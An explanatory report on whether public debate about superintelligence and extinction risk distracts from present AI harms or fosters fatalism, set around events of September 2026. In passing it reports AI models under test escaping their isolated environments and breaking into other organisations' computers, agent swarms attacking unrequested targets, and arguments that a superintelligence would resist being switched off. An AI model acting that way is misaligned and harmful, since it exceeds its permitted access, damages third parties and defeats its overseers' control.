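# Whether debates about long-run AI risk undermine action on AI today

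## What the dispute is about and how it began

For more than a decade, researchers, company heads and politicians have argued in public about whether artificial intelligence could one day outthink people and, if it did, kill them or permanently take control from them. They also disagree about whether this debate is useful. Some say that arguing about superintelligence, which may be unknowable, weakens the will to deal with the harm AI does now. Others say the debate helps people set priorities and brings AI to governments' attention.

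Neither claim depends on how likely extinction is. Someone who believes the danger is real could still think that talking about it frightens people into doing nothing, while someone who finds it far-fetched could welcome the debate for getting ministers to pay attention to AI. Both claims are about how people react to a debate, so surveys, experiments, laws and budgets can provide evidence about them.

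### Terms

Present harms are the damage AI systems do now, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, fraud, job loss and surveillance. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual example is an AI system that escapes its developers' control and kills everyone in pursuit of some goal of its own. A cyberattack that wrecked a country's economy would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because people could rebuild.

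Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. A single system would qualify if it did better science than the best scientists, argued better than the best lawyers and planned better than the best generals. A chess program that beats every human is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess.

The long-run risk debate is the public and scholarly argument about what a superintelligence would be like and whether it would endanger humanity. "Long-run" refers to the subject rather than the date, since several people in the debate now expect the danger within ten years.

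### What "undermine" can mean

A debate can undermine action by using up attention. Newspapers have limited front-page space and researchers have limited time, so attention to extinction leaves less for problems such as face recognition. The debate can also sap motivation if people who follow it conclude that nothing they do will matter. And it can delay laws against present harms or reduce the money for addressing them, if legislators write rules for imagined systems before existing ones or funders move their grants.

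In this report, the distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to present harms or action on them. The futility claim is that picturing superintelligence as unknowable or unstoppable makes people feel that acting is pointless.

A debate could have any of these effects without the others. Stories about extinction could replace stories about deepfakes on the front page while a deepfake bill that already had the votes becomes law. Frightened people could follow every kind of AI harm more closely and still do nothing about any of them. A research council could move money from research on bias to research on extinction without voters noticing. So a poll in which people still worry about their jobs is little evidence of where the money went, and we cannot tell from a budget whether anyone despaired.

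### Why some call superintelligence unknowable

The idea goes back mainly to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, who presented his essay "The Coming Technological Singularity" at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and thought that people would be unable to foresee events once it arrived. He called that point the Singularity.

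People predict one another by imagining what they would do in the other's place, which works when they are about equally intelligent. To predict a far more intelligent mind this way, a forecaster would have to come up with that mind's best ideas, and so would already have to be about as intelligent as it is. The gap in intelligence might also widen fast, because a machine that was better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines.

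It is unclear how much this rules out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, pointed out that people can sometimes predict a result without knowing the steps that lead to it. A weak chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict quite confidently who will win. Vinge did not treat his own argument as a reason to stop thinking either. In the same essay he considered locking such a machine away and building rules into it, doubted that either would hold, and suggested that linking people more closely to computers might be an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence. The futility claim requires the future to be more unknowable than this, or at least an audience that takes the argument to mean that it is.

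### From a philosopher's book to the letters of 2023

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the subject to a wide readership in 2014 with his book *Superintelligence*. He argued that high intelligence can serve almost any goal, and that whatever the goal, it helps to have more resources and to avoid being switched off. A superintelligent machine with a harmless-sounding task, such as making as many paperclips as possible, might therefore destroy people because they were in the way or it had a use for their atoms. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter that summer and wrote that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

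The complaint that long-run AI risk distracts from present harms was in print by 2016. In May of that year the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a program that scored defendants in a Florida county on how likely they were to reoffend. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the program had rated Black people as higher risk nearly twice as often as white people. The program's maker disputed the analysis. In June Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* that worry about an existential threat from AI was a distraction from problems of this kind. She objected that the well-known voices were talking about something else when identifiable people had already been harmed.

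Two public letters in the spring of 2023 spread a dispute among specialists to the wider public. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called in an open letter for all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those who signed it.

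The pause letter was broader than its reputation suggests. Its drafters raised propaganda and job automation in the same passage as loss of control over civilisation. Even so, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors replied within days that the signatories were passing over actual harms for hypothetical ones. They objected to the letter's emphasis as much as to its omissions, and emphasis is hard to measure. The critics have a clearer case against the extinction statement, which doesn't mention bias, fraud or surveillance.

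### September 2026

The largest round of the dispute so far began on one researcher's social media account and reached the president of the United States in less than a week. Several events over the summer had contributed to it. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed, within about a week of each other, that models under test had escaped their isolated environments and gained access to other people's computers, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most capable general-purpose models) had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

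On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He also wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand the stakes but race anyway because they think nobody else would be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his equity to leave, which makes it harder to read the post as marketing. The post had 159 million views by 10 September, according to Newton (2026) in *The AI safety vibe shift*.

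Unlike earlier resignations, this one drew agreement from people still at the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems' actions match human values and intentions, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He also thought the risk from current systems was low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*), a qualification that people tend to leave out when they repeat the 10% figure. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

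Hubinger's figure is one expert's judgement and can't be checked against a record of past extinctions, but it was not an outlier. Nolan points to a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Newton notes that Hubinger had posted such warnings for years to a much smaller audience. Since those earlier posts, Anthropic had become a company worth $965 billion and its models had broken into other organisations' systems. September is therefore poor evidence of what talk of extinction does by itself, because the talk and the incidents arrived together.

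In an early response, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had failed to answer the most essential question, which was what people were supposed to do about the risk.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. First, AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, which could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Second, in the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no better might take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

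That forecast falls between the usual categories of existential risk and present harm, because it describes something that is in itself well short of extinction and that no AI system has yet done. Much of what Amodei wrote about also falls between the two. He lists AI-assisted cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption alongside loss of control.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access of the kind an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
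2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Some of this would need government support, because the law makes it difficult for competitors to coordinate.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the problem of checking that everyone complies.

Amodei, who signed the extinction statement in 2023, thought that year's pause letter made little sense. He argued that the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra months. He wrote that studying those models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

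The other company heads answered within hours. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time and Musk responded "Dario is right" an hour later. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, agreed at 7 p.m. Berkowitz says Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down, although his name is on the 2023 pause letter. Altman also said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until at least 2027, citing safety work, but added that pacing did not mean stopping.

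*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes how others refused or agreed only on certain conditions. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that each company should make its own technology safe, and that legal liability for harm already gave it reason to. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia saw no need for new laws. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies in charge of it. His colleague Mustafa Suleyman shared the aim but objected to Anthropic treating its model Claude as something like a person, which he thought made the risks worse.

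President Trump dismissed the warnings the next day. He called them exaggerated and blamed "negative forces", without explaining whom he meant, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He said he was concerned about China, because "whoever wins AI, wins." Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also warned that hasty regulation would lose the AI race to China. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down on their own if they were worried, and suggested that they were partly motivated by fear of product-liability suits. If they did not slow down, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that protect the regulated firms. Trump later wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation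 despite warnings from tech leaders*.

At the United Nations later that month, Trump proposed calling frontier AI "super intelligence" and repeated that whoever won it would win. Sinha (2026) used the speech to restate the distraction complaint in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, writing that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public discussion of AI that month, as had happened about once a year since the 2023 pause letter. Sinha argues that the language of rogue, humanlike minds misdirects public concern and also derails law and policy. Even if it does misdirect public concern, it does not follow that it derails law and policy.

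Sinha and Trump both reject the warnings but disagree about regulation. Trump thinks the feared events will not happen and that the country needs no new rules. Sinha wants effective regulation and thinks mythological language hinders it.

Amodei returned to the subject in November with principles for legislation. He disputed an idea close to the one behind the futility claim, that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of developers and governments. People who hear "more than 10%" may understand the risk this way or as a fixed chance.

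## The view that talk of superintelligence draws attention from present harms

Some people who call the long-run risk debate a distraction think it distracts researchers, while others worry that it distracts legislators or the public. Timnit Gebru's main objection is that the debate lets companies escape blame.

### Who gets distracted

Four months after her *New York Times* article of June 2016, Kate Crawford addressed the complaint to scientists in *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016), written for *Nature* with the law professor Ryan Calo. They argued that hypothetical situations had come to dominate public debate about AI. The most discussed was a machine that rules or destroys humanity. Hospitals and courts were already using AI, and researchers had no agreed method for assessing its lasting effects on people.

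One of their examples was a program that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most cases but recommended sending home patients with asthma, who are at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the program's training records as needing further care. Someone who knew the hospital's rules could have spotted the mistake, whereas thinking about superintelligence would not have helped anyone find it.

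This is a good argument for studying the systems people already use, but it does not show that worry about superintelligence was the reason so few researchers studied them. Researchers may have stayed away because hospitals and police forces guard their data, or because building a new system does more for a career than auditing an old one. Crawford and Calo gave no count of researchers or grants that had moved from one subject to the other. They also called thought experiments valuable but insufficient.

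Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, is more concerned about lawmakers' attention and money. Her "Gender Shades" research showed that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (Buolamwini 2023), an excerpt from her book *Unmasking AI*, she wrote that playing down existing harms in favour of hypothetical ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention." She calls people "excoded" when AI systems harm them or shut them out. For example, a clinical algorithm might rule out a patient for an organ transplant, or screening software might reject a tenant. When asked about existential risk from superintelligence in *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini* (Strickland), she answered that the "x-risk" that concerned her was being excoded.

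Buolamwini objects specifically to people who rank future harms above present ones, and someone can warn of extinction without doing that. She also supports a ban on autonomous weapons, so she wants governments to address lethal uses of AI.

In June 2023, a few weeks after the extinction statement, the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." The philosopher Huw Price quotes the line in *Big bang, low bar* (2023) as an example of critics who want to push the subject aside. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) summarises the editors' two main objections. The first is that doomsday talk encourages countries to race one another to build AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists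 dominate discussion of the risks. Such a race would do damage even if everybody kept present harms in mind, so the editors' case goes beyond the distraction hypothesis.

The bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI and the falling sky* that extinction makes such good headlines that people repeat the warnings and give them too much weight. They compare this to the Buddhist tale that opens their paper, in which a hare is hit on the head by a falling fruit, decides the earth is ending, and leads a stampede of animals towards the sea. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, Nancy Jecker says she worries most about "what's not being said and where the spotlight isn't." She adds that most people in the technology industry need not fear that a sexist algorithm will deny them a loan or a racist one will deny them parole,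 which would mean that the people who lead the discussion run little risk from the harms they leave out.

Jecker and colleagues cite a 2023 *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists to show that scientists worry about nearer problems. In it, 69% said AI tools could lead to more reliance on pattern recognition without understanding, and 58% said results could entrench bias. The poll was about AI in science, so it is weak evidence on extinction either way. If anything, it counts against the view that talk of extinction distracts people, because these scientists noticed ordinary faults in a year when extinction was in the headlines. Jecker and colleagues would still discuss extinction, alongside present harms, the benefits of AI and other dangers such as climate change.

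Claims about the public have had little supporting evidence. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 and concluded that the dominant stories about AI distract and mislead people. They acknowledge that they studied experts' beliefs about those stories, not the stories themselves. They also did not interview the public.

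Gebru's version of this view is about both attention and blame. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied to the pause letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, writing that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse." They thought the letter had ignored harms including the exploitation of workers, the explosion of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. This was unfair on synthetic media, since they welcomed the letter's proposal for watermarks to distinguish it from real media.

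Two months later, Gebru explained the part about blame in an interview described in *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a 'gold rush'* (Pringle, 2023). She imagined a developer saying, "It's not me that's the problem. It's the tool," and answered that the developer, who had built the tool for profit, was the problem. On this view, people could remember every present harm and still fail to act on it because they blamed the software instead of the company. A survey of what people worry about would not measure whom they blame.

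### The complaint in September 2026

After Jacob Coxon's resignation, critics made much the same arguments as before. The science writer Philip Ball thought that Coxon and Evan Hubinger were sincere, and was more annoyed with the journalists who failed to question them. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), Ball called for urgent laws because of dangers such as fraud, AI-generated child abuse images and deepfakes that subvert democracy. Citing the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe, he wrote that claims about existential threats may create "a convenient smokescreen for the real dangers", whether or not anyone intends it. In the same week, Richard Seymour went further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), treating the warnings as advertising for the product.

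Ball also gives an example that supports Gebru's point about blame. Reporters widely described the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face as having "gone rogue". Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that the model was running without the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that engineers had accidentally left it a route to the internet. He therefore sees the incident as a company's security failure. It could also be a warning about future AI, since a company can be careless with a system that also does things nobody asked it to do.

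The following month, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball blamed years of deference for letting the industry set the terms of debate. When the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god."

Sinha also objects to the word "hallucination". A language model produces true and false sentences in the same way, by predicting which words are likely to come next, but people call only the false ones hallucinations. The word suggests a mind that normally perceives the truth and has had a lapse, so it obscures how unreliable the system is the rest of the time. The word may well mislead some people about AI, but it refers to a present harm, and people would misuse it even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

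Branko Marcetic states the distraction hypothesis most directly in his Jacobin article *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). He grants that a future superintelligence is worth worrying about, but writes that people are so fixated on it that "we're forgetting AI is already causing real harm." His first example is a near miss from the spring of 2026. An analyst at a US special operations command used a chatbot to help write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot falsely listed components for a nuclear weapons programme among the cargo. Military planes had already taken off for an armed boarding when officials checked the report and called off the operation.

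Marcetic learned about the ship from a CNN report published on 18 September, ten days after Coxon resigned and in the middle of the extinction debate. He also links to articles about AI's effect on students that *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* ran on 15 and 22 September. Editors were still covering present harms, though they might have given them more space in a quieter month. The ship also blurs the line between present harms and existential risk. Marcetic thinks a war between the United States and China could turn nuclear and threaten the human species. If so, a chatbot that makes things up could help cause an existential catastrophe without being superintelligent.

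### How attention could run out

Most of these critics say little about how one concern would push out another, but *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* offers a mechanism. Blake Richards, who works on computer science and neuroscience at McGill University, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, wrote the essay with two co-authors for *Noema* magazine in response to the extinction statement.

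People who hold this view start from the premise that lawmakers, researchers and funders have limited time and money. Attention is limited too, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it. A legislator who hears colleagues discussing extinction, for example, may conclude that the subject is important and raise it in a speech, which becomes a cue for somebody else. As a result, a subject can attract far more attention than any of them would have given it on their own.

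Extinction can draw more attention than other harms because people can treat it as infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so even a tiny chance of extinction outranks every ordinary harm. Richards and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because the alternative might be eternal damnation. They point out that people do not reason this way about asteroids. A large one could wipe out humanity, but governments spend relatively little on preventing a strike because the chance is low.

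They add that rules against one danger can get in the way of rules against another. Limits on releasing AI models openly might help prevent a system from spreading across networks beyond human control, but could also make AI less transparent and its markets harder to open to competition.

The mechanism is plausible, but finite attention leads to distraction only if AI's share of it stays roughly fixed. For example, a newspaper might print 100 stories a week, five of them about present harms from AI. If it keeps to five stories on AI and gives three to extinction, present harms drop to two. But the extinction debate might make its editors more interested in AI generally, so that they print twelve stories on it, six about extinction and six about present harms. The seven additional AI stories would then replace stories on other subjects, such as sport or tax policy.

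A journalist who hears colleagues talking about extinction may take the cue to write about extinction, or may decide that AI in general is a good subject. Richards and colleagues concede that discussing rogue superintelligence could draw policymakers' and the public's attention to AI safety, but they fear that such an emotive subject may backfire.

Richards and colleagues also claim that prioritizing existential risk may make people worse at dealing with known risks, but that "the converse is not true." Limited attention cannot explain this asymmetry, because an hour spent on bias is also an hour not spent on extinction. They also argue that work on present problems, such as AI systems that manipulate people, would help prevent extinction, and they expect that people would see the danger coming and have several chances to step in. Someone who thinks a superintelligence could arrive quickly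 or conceal its aims will not accept that expectation. So people who disagree about extinction can agree on the distraction hypothesis, but they will probably disagree about the asymmetry. Richards and colleagues want some research on extinction to continue, and object only to making it a global priority.

### The argument step by step

Most of the critics had made their case in the press, where nobody has to number their premises. Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt it as a formal argument, which they do not attribute to any one critic:

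1. The debate about existential risk has four effects:
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - It leads technology executives to dominate public discussion of AI policy while they advocate self-regulation.
   - It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
   - It leads politicians to aim their legislative proposals at possible future AI.
2. If the debate has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
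3. Therefore, the debate distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect exists, whether the debate caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had set off a rush of investment, and that faster development had then made people worry more. They also did not think extra investment would necessarily distract from present harms, since it could support work on them too. However, investors who want a return have no obvious reason to pay for checks on hiring software.

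Swoboda and colleagues agreed that executives are prominent in policy discussions, but noted that academics, politicians and people from civil society also signed the extinction statement. They attributed the executives' prominence to the power and money they already had, and pointed out that executives have also dominated policy discussions in industries such as tobacco and energy. Executives who resist regulation could distract from present harms, but that is common in any business, and warnings of extinction should strengthen the case for regulating now. However, a list of signatures is poor evidence of influence, because it doesn't show who gets a meeting with a minister. Swoboda and colleagues themselves observe that executives in industries like tobacco usually played down the risks, whereas some AI executives play them up, and the comparison with tobacco doesn't explain this difference.

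Swoboda and colleagues found only limited evidence that companies frame the discussion around future risks. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai called them "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. That summer, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues took this to mean that OpenAI wanted less discussion of all harms rather than more discussion of extinction. They accepted that companies could cause some distraction by talking only about abstract future systems and playing down present harms. But they thought this would be risky, because worried policymakers might regulate more.

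These two incidents are weak evidence. Google was responding to an embarrassment that was already public, so its response doesn't show what its executives raise when they choose the subject. In September 2026, several company heads chose to talk about the dangers of future models.

Swoboda and colleagues answered that politicians had not turned away from present harms. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other faked content, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses (President Trump revoked it in January 2025). Swoboda and colleagues also doubted that the debate about long-run risk was steering legislation, because Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly on the grounds that it overlooked smaller systems. They accepted that politicians could neglect present harms by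 writing rules that applied only once AI reached some future level of ability, but saw no sign of this.

Their examples show that the debate did not stop these politicians from acting on present harms, but it did take up some of the California legislators' time, since they worked on the catastrophic-risk bill before Newsom vetoed it. Those who think the debate is a distraction can point to the British government's AI Safety Summit of 2023, which emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally deal with global problems, much as climate summits give priority to warming over habitat loss.

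They then turned to the second premise, arguing that even if all four effects were real, distraction would not automatically follow, because attention and resources are "not always zero-sum." Worry about one very large risk can lead people to consider the many ways it might come about, including some that already cause harm. They conceded that some distraction was still possible, in practice as well as in principle. For instance, removing biased and toxic material from training data may reduce discrimination without reducing the risk of extinction, so a research team with time for only one project would have to choose which problem to work on.

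Overall, Swoboda and colleagues judged the claims of distraction "largely unsupported". That fairly describes what the critics had published, but an unsupported claim can still be true. The four effects also leave out the simplest kind of distraction, which Crawford and Calo complained of and Richards and colleagues tried to explain. If researchers have too few hours for both subjects, the extinction debate can draw them away from present harms without any hype, lobbying or legislation. Swoboda and colleagues discuss this only briefly, when considering whether attention is zero-sum.

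Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter and campaigns on existential risk. The institute has a stake in the paper's conclusion, but that does not make the reasoning wrong, just as Agüera y Arcas's job at Google does not make the *Noema* essay wrong.

The evidence is a more serious weakness. Apart from individual examples, Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on a 2023 blog analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown while talk of extinction increased. But interest in AI's present harms might have grown faster without this talk. To find out, researchers would need to compare people who have just read about extinction with similar people who have not, as a team in Zurich has done.

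## The view that an unknowable superintelligence makes action seem pointless

The distraction hypothesis doesn't cover people who follow a danger closely but do nothing about it because they think nothing they do will matter. The futility claim is about these people, and the argument for it has three steps:

1. Nobody can plan for what nobody can know. If a superintelligence's abilities and aims are beyond human understanding, people cannot tell which laws or safeguards would help.
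2. A godlike machine takes responsibility off the people who build it. If the machine decides what happens, there seems little point in asking what its makers should have done.
3. Something inevitable leaves nothing to decide. If superintelligence will arrive whatever anyone does, voters have no reason to discuss whether companies should build it.

No single writer develops the whole argument, and most concentrate on one step.

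### Planning for something nobody can describe

In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2016) compared the debate to a quarrel between two churches and argued that both were mistaken. He called people who expect superintelligence "Singularitarians" and people who think real machine intelligence impossible "AItheists". He asked readers to imagine entering a dark room in an unknown building, where they could panic about monsters or turn on the light to avoid bumping into the furniture. The furniture stood for existing problems with AI, such as Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after 16 hours on Twitter because it had picked up Holocaust denial from the messages people sent it.

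Floridi had explained the religious comparison a year earlier in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*. He wrote that nobody can refute Singularitarians because they do not specify what a superintelligence would be like or when it would arrive. He accepted that humanity would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared, but added that it would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse did.

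A minister cannot draft a law after hearing only that something may cause some kind of harm at some time. More specific predictions solve this problem, and some people now make them. For example, Amodei's warning about a swarm of AI agents included a date, a method and an estimate of the damage.

Floridi also relied on his belief that superintelligence was utterly implausible. In 2015 he wrote that digital technologies were "no cleverer than a toaster", which is hard to say of the models that broke into Hugging Face. He later described AI, in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, as successful agency without intelligence, so he could answer that the models broke in without understanding anything. But a system that can break into a computer is dangerous even if it doesn't understand what it is doing.

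The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also doubt that anyone can usefully forecast the distant future of AI, but they say more about how to prepare for it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they consider someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution. That person could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but it would have been "futile to try to predict electricity or computers." They therefore describe a future in which AI is far more advanced than it is today and people still control it, and they do not guess what comes after. The technologies they call "normal" include ones as important as electricity and the internet.

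They want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from damage. Resilience lets people plan for some dangers they cannot describe. For example, a hospital with offline copies of its patient records can recover from an attack by criminals, a foreign state or an AI system that nobody controls, even if its staff did not know which to expect.

Resilience has limits, however, and offline records would be no use against an AI that could kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that there will be time to adapt, because they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society. They reject scenarios in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable, so they think people will be able to see further ahead as time passes. If AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors, as Amodei says, people may not get that chance.

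### Blaming the machine

Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, published "There Is No A.I." in *The New Yorker* in April 2023 and explained the idea in an interview with UnHerd. He objects to treating AI as an alien intelligence, which he says "has a way of paralysing us." He does not object to warnings about the technology, because he thinks people could destroy themselves with it. He would rather call a language model a mash-up of things people have written, and so a kind of collaboration between them.

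Lanier thinks the way people describe AI affects what they can do when something goes wrong. If a chatbot starts declaring its love for a user, engineers who see it as a mash-up can look for the soap operas or fan fiction it was imitating, whereas nobody would know what an alien mind wants or what rule would restrain it. Lanier also wants companies to pay people whose work contributed to an especially valuable output. He did not sign the 2023 pause letter because he thought it mystified the technology. If AI is an alien entity, he asked, "what regulation is good? How do you define harm?"

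Lanier draws a comparison with the Boeing 737 Max, two of which crashed, killing hundreds of people. A flight-correction program was involved in both crashes, but Lanier blames the way the company sold the aircraft, withheld information about the program and trained pilots. Saying only that the software crashed the planes would leave out everyone who made those decisions. Gebru made a similar complaint about developers who blame the tool.

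The interviewer suggested that calling AI a human technology might just be a way to comfort ourselves. Lanier answered that his view demands more work from engineers and regulators, while the mystical view "lets them off the hook" because they can stand in awe of the machine. He still holds this view, and Boran (2026), in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, thought his ideas had become more prescient with age.

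Lanier's description and the alien one are more compatible than he suggests. A system trained on human writing can still do things that neither the writers nor its engineers wanted, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Engineers can also only roughly trace a large model's outputs to particular pieces of writing.

Calling a machine dangerous and wilful also does not have to excuse its owner. In English law, someone who keeps a tiger is generally liable for the harm it does, even if they were careful, because they chose to keep one. A company that builds something it believes might kill everyone is arguably more responsible for any harm than one that believes its product is harmless. Lanier may still be right that people who are in awe of a machine forget to ask about the company, but he offers no studies of this psychological claim.

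E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research who has written articles with Lanier, uses "superintelligence" differently. He thinks it has existed for thousands of years in collective systems, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), and that separating AI from people makes it dangerous and unproductive. Scientists as a group do know more than any one scientist, but the group can act only through its members. People who worry about superintelligence are worried about a machine that can act without people.

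### Treating superintelligence as inevitable

In *The politics of superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that executives and journalists have manufactured a sense that superintelligence is inevitable. Since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have repeatedly promised human-level AI within a couple of decades. He writes that this is soon enough to justify investment now but distant enough to postpone accountability.

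The belief can also be self-fulfilling. Investors put money into AI because they think a breakthrough is near, and researchers take jobs where the money is. Governments hold off on regulation to avoid handicapping their own companies. The resulting progress then looks like proof that nobody could have stopped it.

Citizens hear that AI is too technical for them and that slowing it down would be irresponsible in a global race. O'Sullivan says the result is "learned helplessness". Psychologists coined this term in the 1960s for dogs that failed to avoid electric shocks they could escape, after earlier receiving shocks they could not. O'Sullivan argues that people can decide whether the police should use software to predict crime without knowing how engineers train it, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines.

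This is the most convincing part of the futility claim, because someone who believes an outcome is inevitable has no reason to try to prevent it. But O'Sullivan conflates people who say that superintelligence is coming and nobody can stop it with people who say that it might kill everyone and that governments should therefore stop it or slow it down. The people who signed the pause letter must have thought a pause was possible, and Amodei has explicitly rejected the idea that the odds of disaster are fixed. O'Sullivan himself suggests that developers could have to demonstrate safety before deployment and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research, which many people who fear extinction also want.

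He also gives no evidence that anyone feels helpless, a claim that experiments on fear and fatalism could test. At least one reader of the September 2026 warnings had the opposite reaction. The day after Anthropic employees wrote that AI might kill everyone, the computer scientist Cal Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody has any idea how to build superintelligence. But he called the nearer harms "entirely avoidable" and said the employees' posts were the last straw that led him to advocate intervention.

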